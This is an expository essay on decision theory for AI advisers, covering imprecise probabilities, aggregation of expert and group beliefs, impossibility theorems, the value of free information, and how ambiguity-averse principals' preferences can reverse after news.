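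V(*a*, given P) = the minimum of EU(*a*) over all probability functions in S(P)

Two of the axioms connect S(P) to the report. If P contains only one probability function, the person treats any act as a lottery with those odds. If one act is at least as good as another under every function in P, the person doesn't prefer the other. Together with the remaining axioms, they imply that S(P) lies inside P. So if the AI reports a single probability function, S(P) can only be that function, and everyone the theory describes will maximize expected utility.

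Further axioms make S(P) a copy of P that has shrunk toward its center by a fixed proportion. The formula then becomes

V(*a*, given P) = ε · (lowest EU of *a* over P) + (1 − ε) · (EU of *a* at the center of P)

where ε measures aversion to imprecision. At ε = 0 the person uses only the center, and at ε = 1 only the worst case. The principal who shrinks every range to its middle two-thirds has ε = 2/3, and values the treatment at 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 55 = 51.7. For such a principal, the AI can supply P while the principal supplies u and ε.

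Gajdos and colleagues call one person more averse to imprecision than another if the first prefers precise odds for a bet whenever the second does. The comparison works even if the two people feel differently about money or known risks. The theory assumes expected utility for known odds, but Gajdos and colleagues conjecture that the comparison would also work for people who weight known probabilities, as REU maximizers do. Giraud and Tallon argue in *Are beliefs a matter of taste* that a theory that explicitly includes a person's information can also show whether the person's beliefs are wrong.

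A range for one event may not give the principal enough information. Suppose an AI knows nothing about whether a treatment will work. If it lists two possibilities, "works" and "doesn't work", the center of P gives each a half chance, and the principal with ε = 2/3 values the treatment at 1/3 × 50 = 16.7. If it lists "works", "does nothing" and "does harm", and the principal values both of the last two at 0, the center gives success a one-third chance and the value falls to 1/3 × 33.3 = 11.1. The chance of success ranges from 0 to 1 in both cases. The theory is designed to allow this, because someone might bet differently on an urn that holds two colors in unknown proportions and one that holds five. But it means the AI can change its advice by dividing up the possibilities differently.

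The theory also doesn't explain how to form P. It assumes that P certainly contains the true probabilities, as it does when someone states the limits for an urn. An AI forecasting an illness can rarely be certain of any limits narrower than 0 and 1, so it has to choose a confidence level for its range. A range it is 99 percent sure of will be wider than one it is 80 percent sure of, and will make the same treatment look worse to the same principal. The AI therefore needs to use the same confidence level throughout and tell the principal what it is.

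### Vague experts and conflicting experts

An AI might report a range of 0 to 20 percent because two experts both gave that range, or because one expert said 0 and the other said 20. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, tested whether people treat these situations alike. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine a risk of losing €1,000, about which two experts gave estimates in one of three ways:

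- Risk: both experts gave the same precise probability, such as 10 percent.
- Imprecision: both gave the same range, such as 0 to 20 percent.
- Conflict: one gave the bottom of that range, and the other gave the top.

The midpoint varied from 10 to 90 percent, and the estimates always extended ten points to either side of it. For each case, the researchers found the sure loss that a student considered as bad as the uncertain one. At a midpoint of 10 percent, the average sure loss was €146 for risk, €221 for imprecision and €102 for conflict. On average, these students would therefore pay more than twice as much for insurance when the experts were imprecise as when they disagreed.

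The researchers used the students' answers to calculate matching probabilities, the known chances of loss that the students would find equally bad. The average matching probability was 19 percent when both experts said 0 to 20 percent, and 86 percent when both said 80 to 100 percent. The students thus responded to vague estimates as if the chance of loss were closer to 50 percent than the midpoints of the ranges, 10 and 90 percent. When one expert said 0 and the other 20 percent, the average was only 6 percent.

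Baillon and colleagues suggest that people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain. An expert who says 0 percent is sure there will be no loss, while one who says 20 percent is unsure. In a second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, they asked people for their best estimate of the probability. The estimates matched the midpoints when the experts were vague. When one expert said 80 percent and the other 100 percent, the average estimate was 91 percent, one point above the midpoint. This small difference supports the explanation only weakly. The estimates also didn't differ significantly from the midpoint when the midpoint was 10 percent, the level at which the students in Paris had valued vagueness and conflict so differently.

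Other experiments have given different results. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, cite studies of students by Smithson and of professional actuaries by Cabantous, in which people preferred vague experts who agreed over precise experts who disagreed. A later study by Cabantous and colleagues found no clear difference. The choices in Paris and Rotterdam were also hypothetical. So an AI can't assume that everyone dislikes conflict more than vagueness, or the reverse, and has a reason to tell the principal whether a range comes from conflict or vagueness.

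Gajdos and Vergnaud give an example of what the principal loses otherwise. A company that may build a ski resort asks two climate experts to estimate how often winters will be snowy. The last column of the table shows how much a bet that pays 100 for a snowy winter is worth to a principal whose aversion to imprecision is 0.4 and whose aversion to conflict is 0.6.

| Situation | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Value of the bet |
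| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 |
| Conflict | 1/4 | 3/4 | 35 |
| Vagueness | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 40 |

An AI makes conflict between experts look like agreement if it averages their probabilities, and like vagueness if it reports a range that covers everything they said. The principal in the model evaluates the bet separately with each expert's information, then averages the two values with extra weight on the lower one. When the experts are vague, the principal shrinks each range to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the bet is worth 40 using either expert's information. When they conflict, it is worth 25 using one expert's information and 75 using the other's. An aversion to conflict of 0.6 puts a weight of 0.8 on the lower value, which gives 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 35.

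Procedures that merge the experts' information before the principal sees it can't produce all the preferences that this model allows. In the published version of the paper, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2013) suggest that this may be a reason for experts to pass on more detailed information.

### Merging before or after evaluating

Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, divide theories of ambiguity by whether evaluation or aggregation comes first. In most of them, including maxmin and the smooth ambiguity model, a person calculates an option's value under each probability function, then combines those values according to their ambiguity attitude. The alternative is to turn the option into a single lottery first, then evaluate it like any known risk.

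For a principal who weights known probabilities, the order can change the advice. Suppose an AI reports that the chance of winning 100 is between 0.5 and 0.9. The principal has linear utility, gives a known probability p the decision weight r(p) = p², and puts three-quarters of the weight on the low end of any range.

| Order | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge, then evaluate | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6, and 0.6² × 100 | 36 |
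| Evaluate, then merge | 0.5² × 100 = 25 and 0.9² × 100 = 81, and 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 81 | 39 |

A principal offered a sure 38 should take it if they merge the probabilities first, but should take the gamble if they first evaluate it at each probability. With r(p) = p, the gamble is worth 60 in either order. The principal can use either order if the AI reports the range, but an AI that reports only 0.6 has already merged the probabilities.

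A merged number also reflects a person's attitude to ambiguity as well as their beliefs. Van Oosten and Wang illustrate this with a version of Ellsberg's urn in which the balls that aren't red are blue or yellow. Someone might merge all the possible mixtures into a weight of 0.25 for blue and 0.28 for yellow. These add up to 0.53, although the chance of drawing blue or yellow is known to be two in three. The shortfall comes from the person's dislike of ambiguity. If an AI reported 0.25 as its probability of blue, a principal who also dislikes ambiguity might lower the number again.

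The order matters in a different way when experts learn something new. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, asks whether merging opinions before experts update on evidence should give the same result as merging them afterwards. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is sure of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes sure that it is mild, and Bob remains sure that it is severe. Averaging their new opinions with equal weights makes mild and severe equally likely. Averaging their original opinions with equal weights gives 5 percent to mild and 50 percent to severe, and updating that average on the news of an outbreak raises the probability of a severe one to 91 percent.

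Yang thinks the two results should differ, because the outbreak is evidence that Alice is a poor forecaster and her new opinion doesn't show that. A rule that always gives the same result in both orders and respects the experts' unanimous judgments has to copy a single expert. An AI that passes on only what experts currently believe therefore leaves out some of the evidence about whom to trust.

Combining people's preferences can create an ambiguity attitude that none of them has. *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2026) studies a market of expected utility maximizers who disagree about the probabilities. Under certain conditions, a single ambiguity-averse agent can represent the market, with the same prices and volumes of trade. So an AI that inferred one set of preferences from the market's prices might conclude that people dislike ambiguity when they only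 disagree about the probabilities.

### Counting caution twice

An AI might also adjust the probabilities it reports, for example because its developer wants it to err on the side of safety. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.7 chance of winning 100, but the AI reports 0.6. A principal with r(p) = p² then gives winning a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.49, and takes a sure 40 over a gamble that is worth 49 to them at the correct probability. The AI lowered the probability by a seventh, but because the principal is also cautious, the value they place on the gamble fell by more than a quarter.

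The same thing happens if the AI applies the principal's risk function itself. It reports 0.49, the principal takes this for a probability and squares it, and winning gets a weight of 0.24. Ranges have the same problem. If the AI widens a range from 0.5–0.6 to 0.4–0.7 to be safe, a principal with ε = 2/3 values the treatment at 45 instead of 51.7.

Shading doesn't always make the advice more cautious. Lowering the reported chance that an operation will succeed favors doing nothing, which may be more dangerous. And if the AI shades down the chance of whichever outcome a bet pays on, it will report 0.6 for success when the principal considers betting on success, and 0.2 for failure when they consider betting on failure. These numbers don't add up to 1, so the principal can't use them as probabilities in the REU formula. A principal who knew exactly how much the AI had shaded each number could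 undo it, but it is simpler for the AI to report what the evidence supports and let the principal apply their own caution once.

### Why groups can't simply pool beliefs and values

Taking beliefs from an AI and values from a person involves two parties, and economists have studied how to combine the preferences of several people. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if people agree on the probabilities and maximize expected utility, a group that does the same and respects their unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. This result does not hold when people disagree about the probabilities.

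Suppose two neighbors are considering a new road. Ann has a shop and hopes for heavy traffic, while Ben hopes for a quiet street. Leaving things as they are is worth 0 to both.

| | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the road brings heavy traffic | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility if traffic is heavy | 1 | −1 |
| Utility if traffic is light | −1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the road | 0.6 | 0.6 |

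Ann and Ben both want the road. But if they average their probabilities and add up their utilities, the road is worth 0 and they have no reason to build it. If they use Ann's probabilities and Ben's utilities, as in the belief-value split, the road is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, and they reject it.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this is a general problem. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) summarizes this result and later ones like it as showing that no group can combine the preferences of expected utility maximizers who have different beliefs. More precisely, if the group also maximizes expected utility, combines beliefs and values separately, and always respects unanimity, one member has to act as a dictator.

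Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler responded in 2004 that the unanimity requirement is too strong. Ann and Ben agree about the road only because they disagree about the traffic, so the group has little reason to respect their agreement. If the group must respect unanimity only when people share the same beliefs, it can combine their probabilities using one set of weights and their utilities using another. The belief-value split is then the special case in which the AI has all the weight for beliefs and the person has all the weight for values.

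This solution assumes that everyone maximizes expected utility. Gajdos and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for a much wider range of theories, including maxmin and Choquet expected utility. Besides some standard technical conditions, it assumes that

- the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do
- the members and the group all follow expected utility theory for some shared set of options, such as lotteries with known odds
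- for each member, this set includes two options between which only that member has a preference.

If the group has to respect its members' unanimous preferences, its evaluation must be a weighted sum of theirs, and two members can both have positive weight only if they are neutral toward ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse member with any positive weight must therefore be a dictator, the only member with weight. This is true even if all the members have the same set of priors, so requiring unanimity only when beliefs are shared doesn't avoid the result.

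A variant of their example shows why. Someone will draw a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. Ann gets a prize if it is black, and Ben gets the prize if it is white. Each considers only the worst case, in which the other wins, so both value the draw at 0. Both would prefer a lottery that gives each a 10 percent chance of the prize and otherwise gives it to nobody. But a group that cares equally about Ann and Ben is certain that one of them will win the draw, so it sees no ambiguity. It values the draw at 0.5 and the lottery at 0.1, so it prefers the draw even though both members prefer the lottery.

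Gajdos and colleagues construct a similar example for the smooth ambiguity model. They also find that the group can use a weighted sum if it gives up one of the technical conditions, but then it can no longer assume that an option with better results in every state is better. In a somewhat different framework, Blackorby and colleagues show that combining people is also essentially impossible in the rank-dependent model, which weights known probabilities.

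### When the expert has no stake

Two of these assumptions, including unanimity, no longer hold if one party is an AI that only advises. If an AI supplied Ann's forecast of heavy traffic but had no preference about the road, Ben would be the only person to satisfy. The belief-value split, which would combine the AI's forecast with Ben's values, would rule out the road even though Ben wants it, because he wants it only as long as he expects light traffic. The split overrides the principal's preferences when they depend on beliefs that the AI has corrected, so anyone who accepts it can't require unanimity in every case.

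The other assumption is that each member cares about something the others don't. An AI with no stake can evaluate every outcome with the principal's utilities, so it has no preference between two lotteries when the principal is indifferent. Gajdos and colleagues show that if all members rank the options in the shared set the same way, their evaluations can be combined in a weighted sum even if the members respond differently to ambiguity.

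But a weighted sum is different from substituting the AI's beliefs for the principal's. Suppose a principal who judges bets by their worst case thinks a treatment's chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 100 on success and a bet that pays 100 on failure are then each worth 30 to them. An AI that is neutral toward ambiguity narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.6, and values the bets at 55 and 45.

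| Bet | Principal alone | AI alone | AI's range, principal's attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On success | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| On failure | 30 | 45 | 40 |

A weighted sum of the first two columns would equal the last only if the AI's weight were 0.8 for the bet on success and two-thirds for the bet on failure. No fixed weight works for both, because the AI's evaluations reflect its neutrality toward ambiguity as well as its evidence. So the impossibility theorem doesn't prevent an AI with no stake from advising an ambiguity-averse principal, but the remaining possibility result doesn't describe how to combine the AI's beliefs with the principal's attitude.

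### What the theorems count as belief

Qu (2017), in *Separate aggregation of beliefs and values under ambiguity*, comes closer to the theorem needed for the belief-value split. Qu proposes principles under which a group of people who follow maxmin expected utility must combine beliefs and values separately. The group's set of priors is a weighted average of its members' sets, and its utility function is a weighted average of theirs. Qu proves a corresponding result for capacities in Choquet expected utility. Giving the AI all the weight for beliefs and the principal all the weight for values would seem to produce this split for ambiguity-averse people.

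However, Qu counts the whole set of priors or the whole capacity as belief, so taking beliefs in this sense from the AI replaces the principal's ambiguity attitude with the AI's. The principal who gives black a weight of 0.2 in Ellsberg's original urn values a $100 bet on it at $20. An AI that knows no more about the urn but is neutral toward ambiguity gives black a weight of one third. Using the AI's weight raises the value of the bet to $33 without any new evidence. If the AI were more averse to ambiguity than the principal, the value would fall instead.

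*Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014), later published as *Robust Social Decisions*, requires a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when those preferences are robust, meaning that each member's preference holds under every probability function that member takes seriously. Robust preferences don't depend on how much anyone dislikes ambiguity, so the requirement keeps attitudes separate from beliefs. But it doesn't determine whose attitude to use when the best option depends on which probabilities are right.

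To keep the principal's attitude, the AI has to report what the evidence allows, not the priors or capacity it would use for its own choices. For the urn, it would report that there are between 0 and 60 black balls. A principal with ε = 0.4 shrinks this range to between 18 and 42 and values the bet on black at $20, as before. If the AI then learns that there are at least 25 black balls and at least 25 yellow ones, the range becomes 25 to 35. The same principal shrinks it to between 28 and 32 and values the bet at about $31.

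## What happens when the AI brings new information or carries out a plan?

New information can reverse a principal's preferences even if their utilities and their attitude to uncertainty stay the same. An AI carrying out a plan then has to choose between what the principal wanted at the start and what they would want now. Expected utility maximizers never face this conflict, so they can always welcome free information. People who weight probabilities or dislike ambiguity sometimes do better, by their own standards, if the AI withholds information.

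### Why free information can't hurt an expected utility maximizer

The patient with the damaged knee gave their present knee a utility of 0.7 and the operation a 60 percent chance of success, so they declined it. Suppose an AI offers to analyze a scan for free, and the patient thinks it is equally likely to put the chance of success at 90 or 30 percent. They will have the operation if the AI reports 90 percent, for an expected utility of 0.9, and keep their present knee if it reports 30 percent, for a utility of 0.7. Waiting for the report therefore has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for deciding now.

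The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for every decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Savage included one in his 1954 book.

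The proof compares two sums. Suppose the AI might give any of the reports *k₁* to *kₙ*. A principal who decides now has to choose one act for all of them, so the best they can do is

the maximum over acts *a* of [P(*k₁*) · EU(*a* given *k₁*) + … + P(*kₙ*) · EU(*a* given *kₙ*)]

A principal who asks first can choose a different act after each report, which gives

P(*k₁*) · [maximum over *a* of EU(*a* given *k₁*)] + … + P(*kₙ*) · [maximum over *a* of EU(*a* given *kₙ*)]

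The second sum can't be smaller, because the principal could still choose the same act every time. It is larger unless a single act is best whatever the AI reports.

The theorem assumes that the principal gives up nothing to get the information, updates their probabilities correctly, and then chooses the best act. Good's version covers evidence that the principal learns for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to uncertain evidence, which may better describe the case of someone who reads an AI's analysis and comes away somewhat more confident.

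### How a cautious principal can lose by learning

Good's proof averages the values that the principal's choices will have after each report. An REU maximizer can't do this, for the same reason that an AI can't value scenarios separately and average the results. If the knee patient's risk function is r(p) = p², they would still have the operation after a report of 90 percent, because 0.9² = 0.81 is more than 0.7. Asking the AI therefore gives them a 45 percent chance of a restored knee, a 50 percent chance of keeping the present one and a 5 percent chance of a worse one. The REU is 0.95² × 0.7 + 0.45² × 0.3 = 0.6925, which is slightly less than 0.7, so the patient should turn down the free analysis.

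The 5 percent is the chance that the AI's report leads the patient into an operation that then fails. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it can be rational not to look for evidence when the gains don't make up for the risk of being misled. With a more decisive scan, the gains would make up for that risk. If the AI were equally likely to report a 100 or 20 percent chance of success, the patient would have the operation only when it was sure to work, and asking would be worth 0.7 + 0.5² × 0.3 = 0.775.

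In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) work through a case based on Allais's lotteries, with smaller prizes. Safe guarantees $1,000, while Nearly safe pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2–11 and $1,000 on the rest. The principal values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p². Before choosing, they can find out for free whether their ticket is one of the first eleven.

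| What the principal knows | Safe | Nearly safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the ticket | 1,000 | 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1 |
| The ticket is between 1 and 11 | 1,000 | (10/11)² × 2,000 ≈ 1,653 |
| The ticket is between 12 and 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without the information, the principal chooses Safe. If they learn that the ticket is between 1 and 11, they will choose Nearly safe, and if it is higher, their choice makes no difference. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing Nearly safe now, which is worth $9.90 less to them than Safe. They would pay up to that much not to find out.

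This is awkward for the belief-value split. Suppose the AI knows which group the ticket is in and doesn't tell the principal. If it applies the principal's utilities and risk function to its own probabilities, it will choose Nearly safe whenever the ticket is between 1 and 11. So the principal, judging in advance, should prefer an AI that ignores what it knows. Substituting the AI's probabilities for the principal's has the same effect as telling the principal, even if the principal would not have asked.

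Changing the risk function doesn't remove the problem for someone with Allais's preferences. Once they know that their ticket is between 1 and 11, the choice between Safe and Nearly safe is the same as the choice between the two long shots. They originally preferred the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other, so the news must change their mind about one of the pairs, and when facing that pair they would rather not know.

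Wakker (1988) shows in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that the same argument works for any violation of the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers lottery B to lottery A, but prefers "A if event E happens, otherwise C" to "B if E happens, otherwise C". If they choose between A and B after learning whether E has happened, they will choose B when it has. Learning about E first therefore gives them "B if E happens, otherwise C", which they like less.

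Wakker takes this as an argument for independence, because he would like a theory of rational choice in which people always appreciate free information. The argument assumes that the news changes only the person's probabilities, so it doesn't cover people who avoid a diagnosis out of fear. It also assumes that the person can't commit in advance to choosing A. Wakker admits that some readers may find his defense of these assumptions circular, since he can attribute any apparent counterexample to a change in something other than the probabilities.

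Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might still be a mistake for someone seeking accurate beliefs, even if it serves their other goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that it need not be. If it is reasonable to be cautious in pursuing money, it is also reasonable to be cautious in pursuing accuracy, and some evidence risks making a person's beliefs less accurate. They leave open whether this shows that avoiding evidence can be reasonable or that Buchak's kind of caution is unreasonable.

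### The urn after the news

Ambiguity can cause a stronger reversal. In *Can free evidence be bad* (2016), the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing rules for how such people should choose.

For example, Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A maxmin principal who values money linearly and considers every mix of black and yellow possible can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", with a prize of $100. They tell an AI to bet on "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two in three. Someone then draws a ball, and the AI learns that it isn't yellow while it can still switch to the other bet.

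If there are *n* black balls, the chance of black is now *n*/(30 + *n*) and the chance of red is 30/(30 + *n*). Updating every prior this way, for *n* from 0 to 60, gives the following values.

| | "Red or yellow" | "Black or yellow" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the news | Chance of at least 1/3, worth $33 | Chance of exactly 2/3, worth $67 |
| After learning that the ball isn't yellow | Chance of at least 1/3, worth $33 | Chance of at least 0, worth $0 |

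An AI that follows the original plan keeps the bet on black, while one that asks the principal again, or recalculates from the updated priors, switches to red. Both AIs have the same evidence and serve the same principal, whose utilities and attitude to ambiguity haven't changed.

The preference reverses because yellow balls had made up for any shortage of black ones, so "black or yellow" always covered 60 balls. Once the principal learns that the ball isn't yellow, they face all the uncertainty about black. The less extreme principal, who considers only 18 to 42 black balls possible, also changes their mind, and values red at $42 and black at $37.50 after the news.

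In *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), the economist Marciano Siniscalchi explains what has gone wrong using two properties of expected utility maximizers. Consequentialism means that a person's preferences depend only on what can still happen. Dynamic consistency means that the person is always willing to carry out the plan they thought best at the start. A person has both properties exactly when they follow Savage's sure-thing principle (his counterpart of independence) and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so anyone who makes them has to give up at least part of one property.

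### Following the plan, asking again or changing the update

The simplest AI would do whatever the principal prefers at each moment without considering what they will prefer later. This can guarantee a loss. Suppose the principal starts with a bet on "red or yellow", and the AI pays $10 to exchange it for "black or yellow", which is worth $33 more to them. If the ball isn't yellow, the AI pays another $10 to exchange black for red. The principal is then betting on red, as they would have been without the exchanges, but is $20 poorer. If the ball is yellow, they win the same $100 as they would have before, but are $10 poorer. Siniscalchi rejects this naive choice as irrational because it can lead people to choose an option that is worse whatever happens.

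One alternative is what philosophers call resolute choice. The principal decides at the start what the AI should do after each possible piece of news, and the AI sticks to that plan. This makes free information harmless again. Ye explains in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that evidence makes more plans available. Someone who checks a weather forecast can still take an umbrella or leave it at home whatever the forecast, but they can also take it only if rain is forecast. If they are certain to follow the plan that looked best at the start, having more plans to choose from can't make them worse off. The result also applies to REU maximizers and to choices between more and less informative evidence.

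The cautious knee patient's best plan is to decline the operation whether the AI reports 90 or 30 percent. But a patient who sees the report of 90 percent will want the operation, so a resolute AI would have to refuse the patient's latest request or act before the patient saw the report. It would also need instructions for every kind of news. If something happens that the plan doesn't cover, the AI has to work out what the principal would have decided in advance, which requires a record of their original beliefs as well as their utilities and attitude.

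A principal can instead foresee their later choices and pick the best plan among those they expect to follow, which economists call sophisticated choice. The principal with the urn knows that they will switch to red if they hear that the ball isn't yellow, so they end up with a bet worth $33 if they hear the news and one worth $67 if they don't. They would pay up to $33 for the AI not to tell them. An AI serving such a principal can ask for fresh instructions at every stage, but it should first warn them about the likely reversal and let them decide whether to receive the news or lock in the bet. To give that warning, it has to predict how the principal will choose later.

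The remaining option is to change how the principal updates. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed rules that discard some of the priors after the news, so that the original plan still looks best. Siniscalchi describes one such rule, which keeps as much ambiguity as possible while still favoring the original plan. In the urn, it keeps only priors with at least 15 black balls. The chance of black is then at least 15/45 and the chance of red is at least 30/90, so both bets are worth $33 and the principal has no reason to abandon black.

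Now suppose that neither bet had paid anything on yellow. The principal would have planned to bet on red from the start, so the rule would have discarded nothing after the same news. An AI using the rule would therefore report at least 15 black balls in the first case and possibly none in the second, although the evidence is the same and only the prize for yellow, which wasn't drawn, differs. The split requires the AI to form beliefs without knowing what the principal wants or plans to do, and an AI using this rule can't do that.

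Siniscalchi objects to the rule with a starker case. In the colors used here, the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the principal learns that the ball isn't yellow. If both bets would have paid on yellow and the plan was to bet on black, the rule keeps only the prior with equal numbers of red and black, so the principal treats the choice like a bet on a fair coin. If neither bet would have paid on yellow, the rule keeps every prior. The principal therefore faces no ambiguity in one case and a lot in the other after learning the same thing, which conflicts with Ellsberg's view that ambiguity depends on the information a person has.

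This difficulty doesn't arise for REU maximizers, because they have a single set of probabilities. They can take their original plan into account when they weight the remaining outcomes and still agree with everyone else about how likely each outcome now is. *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive* (2020), also by Campbell-Moore and Salow, concludes that the pursuit of accurate beliefs gives risk-sensitive people no reason to update in an unusual way. So the AI can update its probabilities as usual for these principals, and the only disagreement is about whether the principal's earlier or later preferences should guide the choice.

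### Should the reversal embarrass the principal?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, think these consequences are a good reason to doubt that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They argue that anyone who accepts the choices must also accept behavior that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting past costs affect present decisions.

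Their example of past costs uses the same urn. Suppose the bets pay on yellow only if the principal has paid a fee in advance. If the fee is $30, the principal should pay it and plan to bet on black, because a known two-thirds chance of $100 is worth $67, or $37 after the fee, compared with $33 for betting on red without paying. If the fee is $40, they shouldn't pay and should plan to bet on red. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, the fee no longer affects what they can win, but sticking to the plan still means betting on black if the fee was $30 and on red if it was $40.

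Siniscalchi replies that the fee matters only because it determines which plan was best. The same difference would appear without the fee if one principal had a bet that paid on yellow and another had a bet that didn't. Someone who gives up consequentialism has decided to let the rest of the problem affect later choices, so pointing out that it does isn't a further objection. He shares some of the misgivings about giving up consequentialism, and his own approach gives up dynamic consistency instead.

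Siniscalchi also denies that the principal who refuses the news dislikes information. By refusing it, they learn less but can carry out the plan they prefer now. To separate these two effects, he changes the bets so that information becomes useful. The principal can now bet on "red or yellow" or on black alone. Without news, they choose "red or yellow", which is worth $33. If they could first learn whether the ball was yellow, they could plan to bet on "red or yellow" if it was and on black if it wasn't. That plan wins if any of the 60 black and yellow balls is drawn, so it is worth $67.

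The information is therefore worth $33 to a principal who can commit to this plan. A principal who can't commit will choose "red or yellow" whatever they hear, so the information is worth nothing to them. An AI could provide the commitment by receiving the news itself and placing the bet without asking again. In this example, if the AI kept checking what the principal wants, the principal would lose the whole benefit of the information.

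Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect their opponents to appeal to commitment, and they accept that a smoker may reasonably throw away cigarettes to resist a later craving, because the craving has a physical source. In their view, ambiguity aversion is only a way of modeling the world, so a person who notices that it leads to conflict can change the model. Siniscalchi answers that the preferences are what matter, and that people can already drop a model whose advice they dislike. If people still have conflicting preferences at different times after they have had time to reconsider, he argues, theorists who call them irrational are expressing their own taste for consistency.

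Siniscalchi's reply shows that an ambiguity-averse person can handle the conflict coherently, but it doesn't settle which preference an AI should follow when the person hasn't foreseen the conflict. Most people with an AI assistant won't have foreseen it. They may have given an instruction without intending it to be binding, and the AI can't tell whether they did from their beliefs, utilities and ambiguity attitude, because these are the same either way.

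### How information changes the attitude itself

So far, the principal's attitude has stayed fixed while their beliefs changed. *Learning under ambiguity* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this is realistic. In the experiment, 64 finance students in Rotterdam priced options on stocks that had recently entered the New York Stock Exchange. For example, one option paid €20 if the stock rose by more than 0.5 percent on its 21st trading day, and another paid €20 if it fell by more than 0.5 percent. The students didn't know which companies they were betting on. They saw no past returns for one stock, the first five days of returns for another, and the first twenty days for a third.

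The researchers described each student's willingness to bet on an event E by

W(E) = (*a* − *b*)/2 + (1 − *a*) · P(E)

for events that are neither impossible nor certain. Here *b* measures pessimism and *a* measures insensitivity to likelihood. If *a* is 0, a one-point rise in the probability adds a full point to the weight, and if *a* is 1, the probability makes no difference.

The weights on an event and its opposite add up to 1 − *b*, whatever the student believes, so the researchers could calculate *b* from the prices of opposite bets. To find *a*, they compared the price of a bet on either of two mutually exclusive events with the prices of bets on each. The sum of the weights on the two events exceeds the weight on the combined event by (*a* − *b*)/2. Once they knew *a* and *b*, they could calculate the students' probabilities from the same prices, after correcting for any curvature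 in the students' utility for money.

The median insensitivity was 0.32 with no information and 0.19 after twenty days of returns. Five days of returns made no significant difference. Pessimism was close to zero throughout and didn't fall between no information and twenty days. If anything, the students were slightly optimistic, especially after five days. Individual students' pessimism was also more stable from one stock to another than their insensitivity.

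These results suggest that part of the attitude an AI measures in its principal comes from the principal having little information. Suppose a principal with linear utility and no pessimism has an insensitivity of 0.32 when they know nothing about an investment. The AI records this attitude, then studies the investment and reports an 80 percent chance of winning €100. Using the recorded attitude, it gives winning a weight of 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.704, so it values the bet at €70.40 and recommends a sure €72 instead. But if the AI's evidence lowers the principal's insensitivity to 0.19, the weight rises to 0.095 + 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.743. The bet is then worth €74.30 to the principal, who would prefer it to the sure €72. By holding the attitude fixed, the AI responds too weakly to its own report.

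The statistical evidence that insensitivity declined is only moderately strong, with a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between no information and twenty days of returns. The students also saw a stock's past returns, and an AI's forecast might affect people differently. If people can't see the evidence behind a forecast, their insensitivity may not fall at all. Better information probably won't eliminate it entirely, because people also respond too weakly to differences between known probabilities. Even after twenty days of returns, the students' choices differed significantly from expected utility theory.

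Baillon and colleagues also show that their average results fit a set of priors that shrinks as people learn more, combined with an alpha-maxmin attitude to the priors that remain. On this interpretation, much of the fall in insensitivity is a change in belief, which an AI should replace along with the principal's other beliefs. But α, the weight on the worst case, may change too. It was about 0.39 with no information, so the students gave more weight to the best case than to the worst. In one analysis, the students became more optimistic as they learned more. When Baillon and colleagues included students' inconsistent answers in another analysis, they couldn't rule out that α stayed the same.

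An AI can reduce this problem by measuring the principal's attitude again after explaining its evidence. If it has to act before then, the experiment gives it more reason to carry over the principal's earlier pessimism than their earlier insensitivity.

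## Is the attitude something people endorse, or a mistake?

People seem to endorse part of their attitude to uncertainty, but another part looks like a mistake. Many people stand by their caution after thinking it over. They also misjudge options that are hard to evaluate, and these misjudgments can look just like an attitude to risk. An AI adviser has good reason to respect an attitude that people endorse on reflection but to correct a mistake, so it needs to know which one it has measured.

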